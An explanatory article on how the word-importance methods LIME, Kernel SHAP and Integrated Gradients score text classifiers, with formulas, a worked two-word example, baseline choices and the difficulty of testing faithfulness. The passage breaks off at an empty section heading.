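# LIME and Integrated Gradients for Text Classifiers: How They Work, Where They Fail and How They Are Tested

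## What word-importance scores are meant to show

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read the reason for a particular decision off those numbers. Word-importance methods try to explain a decision by giving each word in the text a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Two of the best-known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

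### From text to probability

A neural classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Good" is usually one token, while a rarer word may become several. It then looks up an embedding for each token: a list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard version of BERT, a network that appears in many studies of these methods. Training sets the embeddings, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar lists. Further layers mix the embeddings, so that what the network computes at the position of "good" can depend on a "not" beside it. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

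p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 for "positive" leaves 0.1 for "negative".

A classifier gives a text x a probability f(x) of belonging to the class of interest. A set of word-importance scores for a text of n words is a list (a_1, …, a_n) with one number per word. A positive number means that the word raised f(x), and a negative number means that the word lowered it. The scores are also called feature importances or attributions, and software usually displays them as coloured highlighting over the text. They are assigned to words because readers can understand words but not embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues also include a baseline in the definition, which is a second input that represents the absence of information and against which the method measures every contribution. They argue that when people blame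 an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause.

### What people want the scores for

Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned with whether people could trust a prediction enough to act on it, or a model enough to deploy it. One of their examples is a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier than a neural network. It used single words to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, which supports the explanation. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but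 has no proper connection with it. The accuracy figure did not reveal this, presumably because the test posts had the same headers.

Scores can also help someone choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the classifier with the higher validation accuracy was much worse than the other. A reader could see this from the highlighted words but not from the accuracy.

Other uses carry higher stakes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer who wants to trace an error to the feature that caused it, and American lenders, who must by law give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. A wrong explanation does harm in each case. For example, the clinician may rely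 on the model for bad reasons, and the developer may fix the wrong thing.

Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They think explanations become necessary when people cannot state everything they want from a system in measurable terms. The newsgroup classifier fits that description because it scored well on accuracy, but its users wanted something that accuracy did not measure.

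### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

A list of scores can be good on one of four properties and bad on another, and treating the four as one has caused much confusion.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep the two apart, because they found that many papers conflated them or didn't say which one they were measuring. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here. An implausible explanation can also be useful, as the newsgroup classifier shows. "Posting" is an absurd reason for calling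 someone an atheist, and the explanation was valuable because it exposed this fault, which a method that favoured sensible-looking words would have hidden.

Stability is how little the scores change when someone reruns the method or alters the input in ways that should not matter. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two stability checks from Ding and Koehn, one that perturbs the input and one that changes the model's configuration. If two runs on the same text put different words at the top, a reader who saw only one run would overestimate how reliable its ranking was. Passing a stability check is weaker evidence than failing one, because a method that always gave the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 would pass perfectly. A change in the scores is not always a fault, either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026)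 points out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can differ in their internal mechanisms, so contradictory scores for the same text might each be right for the model they came from.

Usefulness depends on what the reader is trying to do. A common measure is simulatability: how well someone can predict the model's output on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim called the task "forward simulation/prediction". A person receives an explanation and an input, and has to give the output that the model would give, regardless of the true answer. That condition is important, because a person who simply solved the classification problem would miss every case in which the model is wrong. In the version that Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, use, the predictor first studies examples with explanations and then predicts the model's output on fresh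 texts that come without any. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps with those predictions. (The word has another sense in older work: *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses "simulatability" for the transparency of an entire model.)

A useful explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the mistakes, even though the highlights would bear no relation to the words the model used. A faithful explanation can also be of little use, for example if it spreads small weights over several hundred words.

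### Why no list of correct scores exists

For a linear classifier the right scores are not in much doubt. The classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word in the text to get its logit, so a word's contribution to the logit is its weight. A neural network contains no such entry for each word, and the difficulty already appears in a text of two words. Take an imaginary classifier of film reviews with these outputs:

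| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty text) | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 |

How much did "good" contribute to the output for "not good"? Added to the empty text, it raises the probability by 0.4. Added to "not", it lowers the probability by 0.3. Both figures are true of this classifier, and they have opposite signs. Working with logits does not help: the two effects become roughly +2.2 and −1.8. There are at least three reasonable ways to reduce the table to one number per word, and they disagree:

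| Way of measuring | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the word joins an empty text | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Output for "not good" minus output without the word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Average of the two | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.4 |

The probability falls by 0.4 between the empty text and "not good", so only the averaged scores add up to the change they are supposed to explain. But the average makes "good" look almost irrelevant, even though the word changes the output substantially in each context. If the two words acted independently, "not good" would get 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8. It gets 0.1, and the 0.7 difference comes from the combination of the two words. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "linearity assumption" for the idea that each part of the input contributes independently. They say that treating highlighted words as an explanation relies on this assumption, but they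 do not endorse it.

Sentiment models do behave somewhat like this. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) studies an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time. The paper compares the model's positive scores for phrases with and without a negating word. "Interesting" scores high and "not interesting" scores low, while "not so good" and "not too bad" end up near neutral. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) measures the joint effect directly, also in an LSTM. It takes the score of a whole phrase, such as "isn't very interesting", and subtracts the scores of the negation and of the phrase it negates. Applied to the example, with every score measured from the empty text, this subtraction gives −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.7.

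An explanation can also score pairs of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that do this because single-word scores miss interactions. But a 200-word review contains 19,900 pairs, and pair scores still miss any effect that depends on three words at once. Listing the output for every possible subset of words, as the small table above does, would take more than a million entries for a twenty-word sentence, so an explanation short enough to read has to leave some information out.

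Even the entries in the table are less reliable than they look. The 0.4 for "not" is the output for a review containing only that word, and the complete reviews used to train a classifier probably included nothing like it. Madsen and colleagues argue that standard training therefore does not clearly define what the output would be if a word were absent. They work for Guide Labs, a company that trains its own interpretable language models, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on their product. The designer of a scoring method has to decide what absence means, and different decisions give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

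People cannot supply the missing answers either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if a person could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human annotators can mark the words that ought to decide whether a review is positive, but agreement with their marks is evidence that the scores are plausible, not that they match the model's reasoning. If the model decides for bad reasons, its scores should disagree with the annotators' marks.

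Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly, by checking for consequences that faithful scores should have. For example, they might delete the highly scored words and see whether the probability falls, or build a model whose reliance on certain words they know in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, in every empirical test they could think of, a bad result could be due to the scoring method, the model or the test's altered inputs, and the result alone could not show which. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds that most measures can at best rank methods against one another, because there is no absolute scale without known correct scores. Even the rankings can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. The proof does not establish how often such conflicts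 occur.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail somewhere. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. On that view, a method could be faithful enough for short film reviews but not for question answering, so anyone who uses it needs evidence from their own setting.

LIME and Integrated Gradients differ in how they represent a word's absence and how they divide an effect that several words produce together. LIME runs the model on copies of the text with some words deleted and uses the resulting probabilities. Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the embeddings change, along a path from a baseline to the actual text.

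## How LIME computes its scores

LIME needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It makes thousands of copies of the text with different words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the remaining words. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the scores. The same procedure works for a support vector machine, a BERT classifier or a commercial model available only through an API, as long as the user can query it enough times.

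Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a text x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f, π_x gives altered texts more influence the closer they are to x, and Ω penalises complexity. For text they choose a linear g, and Ω simply forbids it to use more than K words.

### The algorithm for text

LIME first lists the d distinct words of the text. It then describes each altered copy with a string z′ of d ones and zeros, where 1 means a word is present and 0 means it is missing, so the original text is all ones. The surrogate uses only these strings, while the classifier receives the altered text z itself and can convert it to embeddings or any other representation.

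To choose which words to delete from each copy, the standard LIME package then draws a number between 1 and d, each equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). A copy therefore loses about half its vocabulary on average. LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten disappear.

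This last behaviour is optional, and the LIME package's documentation recommends switching it off if the classifier uses word order, as BERT and most current classifiers do. Each position in the text then gets its own score, and the package replaces each deleted word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of closing the gap. The ferret toolkit, which explains BERT-like models, runs LIME with the setting off.

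The classifier gives each copy a probability f(z) for the class of interest. With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately. It then weights the copies by closeness to the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. For text, D is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The package compares the copy's string of ones and zeros with the all-ones string of the original. If a share t of the distinct words is missing, the cosine is √(1 − t), and the weight in the package becomes

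exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)),

with ν = 0.25 by default. A copy that lacks a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that lacks half has 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths has 0.02. Only the number of missing words matters, so deleting "not" from a review takes the copy no further from the original than deleting "the".

The surrogate has the form g(z′) = w_0 + w_1 z′_1 + … + w_d z′_d, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared loss

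L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

summed over all the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues first cut the vocabulary down to K words with Lasso, a kind of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, words enter the model, and LIME stops when it has K of them. It then refits those K words by ordinary least squares. A final coefficient of 0.2 means that, other words being equal, the surrogate predicts a probability 0.2 higher when the word is present.

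The package selects words differently from the paper. Unless the user asks for Lasso, it adds words one at a time when K is 6 or less. For larger K, it fits a model to all the words and keeps the K words with the largest coefficients. The default K is 10. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients.

### Defaults and cost

Mardaoui and Garreau give the main defaults as 5,000 copies, a kernel width of 25 and a ridge penalty of 1. (The package multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its width of 25 corresponds to the ν = 0.25 above.) They consider the ridge penalty negligible for documents with a few dozen distinct words, because the loss grows with the number of copies and, with 5,000, is much larger than the penalty.

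They are much less comfortable with the kernel width, and know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 on the ν scale and positive above 0.2. A user who kept the default would report that the word counted in favour of the class, and another who wanted a tighter neighbourhood would report the opposite.­

Other libraries implement LIME with different defaults. Interpreto, for example, makes 100 altered texts, uses a perturbation probability of 0.5 and explains logits. If each word of a 200-word review has a 50% chance of being deleted, nearly every copy is missing between 80 and 120 words, whereas the original package also produces copies missing five or 195. LIME scores from two libraries may therefore measure different things, and readers can compare scores across studies only if the studies report their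 settings.

LIME spends almost all of its computing time running the classifier, and the size of the training set doesn't affect that time. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. Because the copies are random, a second run gives somewhat different scores, but Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows.

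### The calculation for "not good"

A two-word text has only four possible copies, so this calculation uses the imaginary film-review classifier's outputs for all of them and needs no sampling.

Suppose first that all four have equal weight. The best coefficient for each word is then the average of its two effects, +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not", and the constant w_0 is 0.675.

Now suppose the empty text has no weight because it is too unlike the original. The surrogate has three coefficients and only three texts to match, so it matches them exactly. The scores become the effects of deleting each word alone, which are −0.80 for "not" and −0.30 for "good".

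| Text | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, empty text ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty text) | 0.5 | 0.675 | 1.2 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.1 |

The score for "good" has changed from slightly positive to clearly negative, although the classifier is the same. If the other three texts keep equal weights, the sign flips when the weight of the empty text drops below 0.6. LIME's default kernel has nearly the same effect as ignoring the empty text. It gives that text a weight of about 0.0003, compared with 0.50 for each one-word text, and fitting the four texts once each with those weights produces scores of almost exactly −0.80 and −0.30.

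Neither fit uses the package's sampling scheme. For a two-word text, the package would delete either one word or both with equal probability, so about half of its 5,000 copies would be empty, and the intact text would appear only once, as the first row of the data. With the default kernel and ridge penalty, the scores are about +0.14 for "good" and −0.36 for "not". The ridge penalty is no longer negligible because so little of the total weight falls on the intact and empty texts. LIME is unnecessary for a two-word text, but the example shows how much the choice of altered texts and weights can matter when words interact.

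### Two limits that its authors conceded

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the presence or absence of words may not be enough to explain some model behaviour. Their example is an image model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", which a list of important patches cannot explain. In text, a classifier might respond to the order of the words. LIME deletes words but never reorders the rest, so its altered copies cannot isolate that effect. LIME also scores only words that the text contains, so it cannot show that a review got a low score because it lacked any word of praise.

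Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a classifier may be highly nonlinear even near the text, in which case there may be no faithful linear explanation. The equal-weight surrogate above is off by 0.175 on each of the four probabilities, and no other coefficients give a lower squared loss. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered texts and showing the result to the user. The package returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with the altered texts weighted as in the fit.

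A surrogate can have a high R² and still predict poorly on copies that the kernel gives little weight. R² is about 0.63 for the equal-weight fit and 1 for the fit without the empty text, but the second surrogate predicts an impossible probability of 1.2 for the empty text. A perfect fit is unlikely with thousands of copies and a few dozen words, but R² still mainly reflects the copies with the most weight.

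The surrogate does not have to be linear. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treat LIME as one combination of three replaceable parts: a representation of the input, a sampling method and a simple model. Using a small decision tree as the simple model could represent the rule for "not good" exactly, as conditions on which words are present, but would no longer give one number per word.

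### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's linear surrogate but replaces the kernel that weights the samples. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) object that LIME's kernel was chosen by rule of thumb, and they start instead from three requirements. The scores and the constant must add up to the classifier's output for the full text. A missing feature must score zero. If the classifier changes so that a word's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, the word's score must not fall.

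The Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are the only set of additive scores that meets all three. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text, taken over every possible order of adding the words one by one. With two words, each word's value is again the average of its two effects.

Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression recovers these values if it has no complexity penalty and gives each altered text the weight

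(M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k)),

where M is the number of words, k is the number still present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text. In practice the software treats these infinite weights as constraints, so the surrogate must match both texts exactly. For "not good" the constant has to be 0.5 and the two scores have to add up to −0.4. The result is +0.05 and −0.45, the same scores as in the equal-weight fit, but all the error now falls on the one-word texts, which the surrogate misses by 0.35 each.

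On longer texts, Kernel SHAP's weighting differs greatly from LIME's. For a text of ten distinct words, Kernel SHAP gives a total weight of 1 to all the copies with one word missing, 0.36 to those with five missing, and 1 to those with only one word left. LIME samples each length equally often, and its corresponding totals are proportional to 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02. Kernel SHAP therefore gives as much weight to a word's effect when it is nearly alone as to its effect in an almost complete text. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two kernels and reports that the choice between them significantly affects how non-linear effects are divided among the features.

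The uniqueness proof takes the outputs for incomplete texts as given, so it does not determine which scores are right. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common definitions of those outputs. One replaces the missing features with reference values regardless of which features remain, and the other averages over the values that are likely given the remaining features. The two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent.

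### Surrogates for generated text

A large language model that writes a summary or an answer has no class probability to explain. Its input may also be thousands of words long, and every altered copy requires another call to the model. Researchers have kept the surrogate but changed what it predicts, what they delete from the input and how many altered copies they need.

If the model's probabilities are available, the surrogate can predict the probability that the model will produce its original response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes whole sentences from the documents given to a model and fits a Lasso regression to the logit of that probability. It uses the logit because a linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. It samples uniformly from all subsets of sentences and uses no closeness weights. In one example with Llama-3-8B,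 32 altered copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The regression can work with fewer copies than coefficients because only a handful of sentences usually affect a given statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens.

Small samples are riskier without Lasso. *LAMP* (2025) runs LIME as a baseline on language models with only 50 altered texts, deletes roughly 10 to 30% of the words in each, and fits ordinary least squares to the class probabilities. Once a text has 50 or more words, that regression has more coefficients than data points, so it has no unique solution. A weak result for LIME in such a comparison may be due more to the small number of samples than to the method.

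Many commercial models return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) turns that text into a number by measuring how similar the output for an altered copy is to the original output, for example with the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Its variant of LIME limits the number of copies to a multiple of the number of text units, such as ten per unit, and alters only a few units in each copy. It scores sentences first, then breaks the important ones into phrases or words. In the paper's tests, some of the text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on the model's own probabilities.

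*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) fits a weighted linear model to the distance between the output distributions for the original and altered prompts. The distance doesn't capture which way the output changed, so the coefficients can show that a word affects the output but not which answer it makes more likely.

The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated calls to the model after training. The researchers train a neural surrogate on many of the model's prompts and responses, then use it to train a second network that identifies the influential sentences in a new prompt. This is fast, but the method doesn't check the result by altering the new prompt and querying the model. The researchers describe the method as observational rather than causal.

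Another approach, used in *LIME-LLM* (2026), is to have a language model fill the gaps in the altered texts with fluent wording, so that the classifier doesn't have to judge broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* reports a 34 to 135% improvement over standard LIME in ROC-AUC, which measures how well the scores rank one set of words above another. The scores also mean something different, since each now measures a word's effect relative to whatever the language model wrote in its place.

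Other methods let the surrogate include combinations of words. For "not good", adding one term for the pair, the joint effect of −0.7, is enough to reproduce all four probabilities. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few combinations that matter in a long input, and reports much better faithfulness than single-feature scores when the input is too long for older interaction methods. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needed only a tenth as many model calls as SPEX because it first fits boosted decision trees, many small trees added together, to the model's outputs on altered inputs. It relies on the observation that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. It reconstructed the outputs 20% more faithfully than single-feature methods.

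## How Integrated Gradients computes its scores

Integrated Gradients uses a classifier's gradients, so unlike LIME it needs access to the network itself. It gradually moves the embeddings of all the words from a baseline to their actual values, without deleting any words, and adds up how much each word contributes to the resulting change in the output.

### Why the gradient at the text is not enough

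In a linear classifier, a feature contributes its weight times its value. The closest equivalent to a weight in a neural network is the gradient, so an obvious way to score an input number is to multiply it by its gradient. This method, called gradient × input, needs one gradient calculation.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how it can fail with a network that has only one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

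ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2. Only the change in x can explain the output's rise from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0. Something similar can happen when a classifier gives a review a probability close to 1 for one class, because a small change in any word then hardly changes that probability.

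Averaging the gradient from 0 to 2 solves the problem. The gradient is 1 on the first half of this range and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the entire change in the output.

### The formula and the step count

Integrated Gradients does the same for networks with many inputs. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th input number is

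IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line. Software approximates it by a sum over m points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m.

Each point requires one gradient calculation, which covers all the input numbers at once, so adding words to a text doesn't in itself require more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear.

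For a text classifier, x consists of the embeddings of all the tokens placed end to end. A text of 20 tokens in standard BERT has 20 × 768 = 15,360 input numbers, each with its own score. A token's score is the sum over its 768 dimensions, which equals the dot product of the averaged gradient and the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline's. Large positive and negative scores within one embedding can cancel, so a token can have a total near zero even if it affected the classifier's output. If a word consists of several tokens, their scores also have to be combined. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) add them in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*.

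The user also has to decide whether F is a probability or a logit. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) combines both options with two baselines and two step counts (100 and 1,000), which gives eight versions of Integrated Gradients.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust experiments to show whether an attribution method works, so they based their argument for Integrated Gradients on axioms, or properties they thought any such method should have.

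Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradient × input violates this in the one-input example. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also argues that LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity, since its altered copies of the input may all fall in a region where the output is flat. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

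Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, however their layers are built. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, lack this property.

Completeness means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. Completeness also implies sensitivity, since if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature's score must equal the whole difference in output.

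Linearity requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if a classifier averages the outputs of two others, its scores must be the average of theirs.

These axioms do not single out the straight line, since scores computed along other paths from the baseline to the input can satisfy them too. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it preserves symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the text and the baseline, they must get equal scores. (The original claim that this makes the method unique is in dispute, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replace it with claims based on other axioms.)

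Shapley values, which average over many paths, also satisfy all these axioms but can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives the second input 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. The researchers concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

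### The calculation for "not good"

The imaginary film-review classifier has outputs for four texts, but Integrated Gradients also needs outputs for words that are only partly present. Let n stand for "not" and g for "good", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula

F = 0.5 − 0.1n + 0.4g − 0.7ng

reproduces all four outputs. In a real classifier, an embedding with hundreds of dimensions would take the place of each of these two numbers.

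The gradient is −0.1 − 0.7g for "not" and 0.4 − 0.7n for "good". On the straight line from the empty text to "not good", n and g rise together from 0 to 1, so each averages 0.5. The scores are therefore −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good". They add up to −0.40, which is the output for "not good" (0.1) minus the output for the empty text (0.5).

| Calculation | "not" | "good" | Sum | Correct sum |
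|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text as baseline, exact integral | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Empty text as baseline, 2 steps | −0.625 | −0.125 | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Empty text as baseline, 35 steps | −0.46 | +0.04 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| "good" as baseline, exact integral | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With two steps, the sum uses only the gradients at α = 0.5 and α = 1. This gives too much weight to the end of the path, where the two words interact most, so the scores add up to −0.75 instead of −0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total, which would catch this error, and using more steps if the check fails.

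The check is less informative about the scores for single words. In this example, 35 steps bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but the score for "good" is off by 20%. Errors of opposite sign could also cancel in the total. The error also depends on where the software places its points. Here, a single point in the middle of the path would give the exact answer because the gradients change at a constant rate.

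The last row starts from the text "good" instead of the empty text. The word "good" doesn't change along this path, so its score is zero, and "not" accounts for the whole drop from 0.9 to 0.1. These scores are as correct as those in the first row, but they explain why "not good" scores lower than "good", while the first row explains why "not good" scores lower than an empty text.

Aghababaei and colleagues studied BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They found that "not" received most of the score in phrases like "are not lazy", although they wanted the whole phrase to carry it. To fix this, they add up the scores of words that belong together grammatically. For "not good", this would give −0.40 for the phrase, which hides the words' opposite signs but avoids having to divide their joint effect between them.

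### No neutral baseline for text

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys no signal. For images, they use a black picture, which is a valid input that people readily see as empty. The two requirements can conflict for a two-class text classifier. If F is the probability of "positive", an output near zero means the classifier is confident the text is negative, whereas an undecided classifier would give 0.5.

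Researchers have mainly used four baselines for text, and there is an objection to each:

- The zero vector replaces every embedding with zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer it because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, but they admit that it is not a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) blames it, tentatively, for scores that showed no discernible pattern.
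- The padding token fills up short texts so that a batch has equal length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that its embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word.
- The mask token stands in for hidden words while a model such as BERT learns to guess them. Enguehard prefers it because training should have placed it about equally close to every word. But that training hides only part of a sentence, while the baseline for ordinary Integrated Gradients masks all of it.
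- The average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary is central by construction, but it need not correspond to any token that the model has seen.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured the model's output at two of these baselines, masks and padding. The output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding for a sequence of 25 tokens, and 0.07 and 1.12 for 100 tokens. For a single token, the two outputs were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed the padding embedding, contrary to Enguehard's assumption that it is untrained.

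The choice of baseline can change the scores a great deal. Enguehard ran Integrated Gradients on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), using three sets of film reviews: SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which consist of single sentences, and IMDB, which has longer texts. In all nine combinations, replacing the padding baseline with the mask baseline raised comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-scored words are removed. The rise was smallest for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes (from 0.201 to 0.307) and largest for DistilBERT on IMDB (from 0.186 to 0.534). Sufficiency, the fall when only the top-scored words remain, also improved in every combination. Gradient × input has no baseline, and its comprehensiveness hardly differed between the two sets of results, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the gain.

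Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite on BERTAgent. They compared all four baselines on tweets, film reviews and personal stories, using 300 steps and similar deletion measures. The effect was weak, but the mask baseline was consistently the worst, by a statistically significant margin. They recommend the zero vector. Enguehard had found the mask better for RoBERTa too, so the type of network alone cannot explain the disagreement. The tasks also differ, and BERTAgent outputs a rating rather than a class probability. Anyone explaining a new classifier should therefore compare baselines on it rather than rely on either recommendation.

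Aghababaei and colleagues also found that the mask baseline had the smallest approximation error but scored worst on the deletion measures. A sum close to F(x) − F(x′) shows that the software computed the integral accurately, not that the baseline was a good choice. The deletion measures barely changed above 50 steps, while the approximation error kept falling until about 300.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes another way the baseline can decide the result. If the output is flat along the whole path, every score is zero, even though a different baseline might have given large scores. The paper presents this as a failure of the method, but the text and the baseline then have the same output, so there is no difference to explain and completeness requires the scores to add up to zero. The example is better evidence that a user can pick a baseline that makes an important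 word look irrelevant.

Averaging over several baselines does not necessarily make the choice of baseline less important. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over baselines on the straight line between an initial baseline and the input, so the result still depends on where the line starts. The averaged scores also no longer satisfy completeness. With baselines spread evenly along the line, "not" gets about −0.28 and "good" about −0.03. The score for "good" has changed sign again, and the two scores add up to about −0.32 instead of −0.40.

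### The points between words

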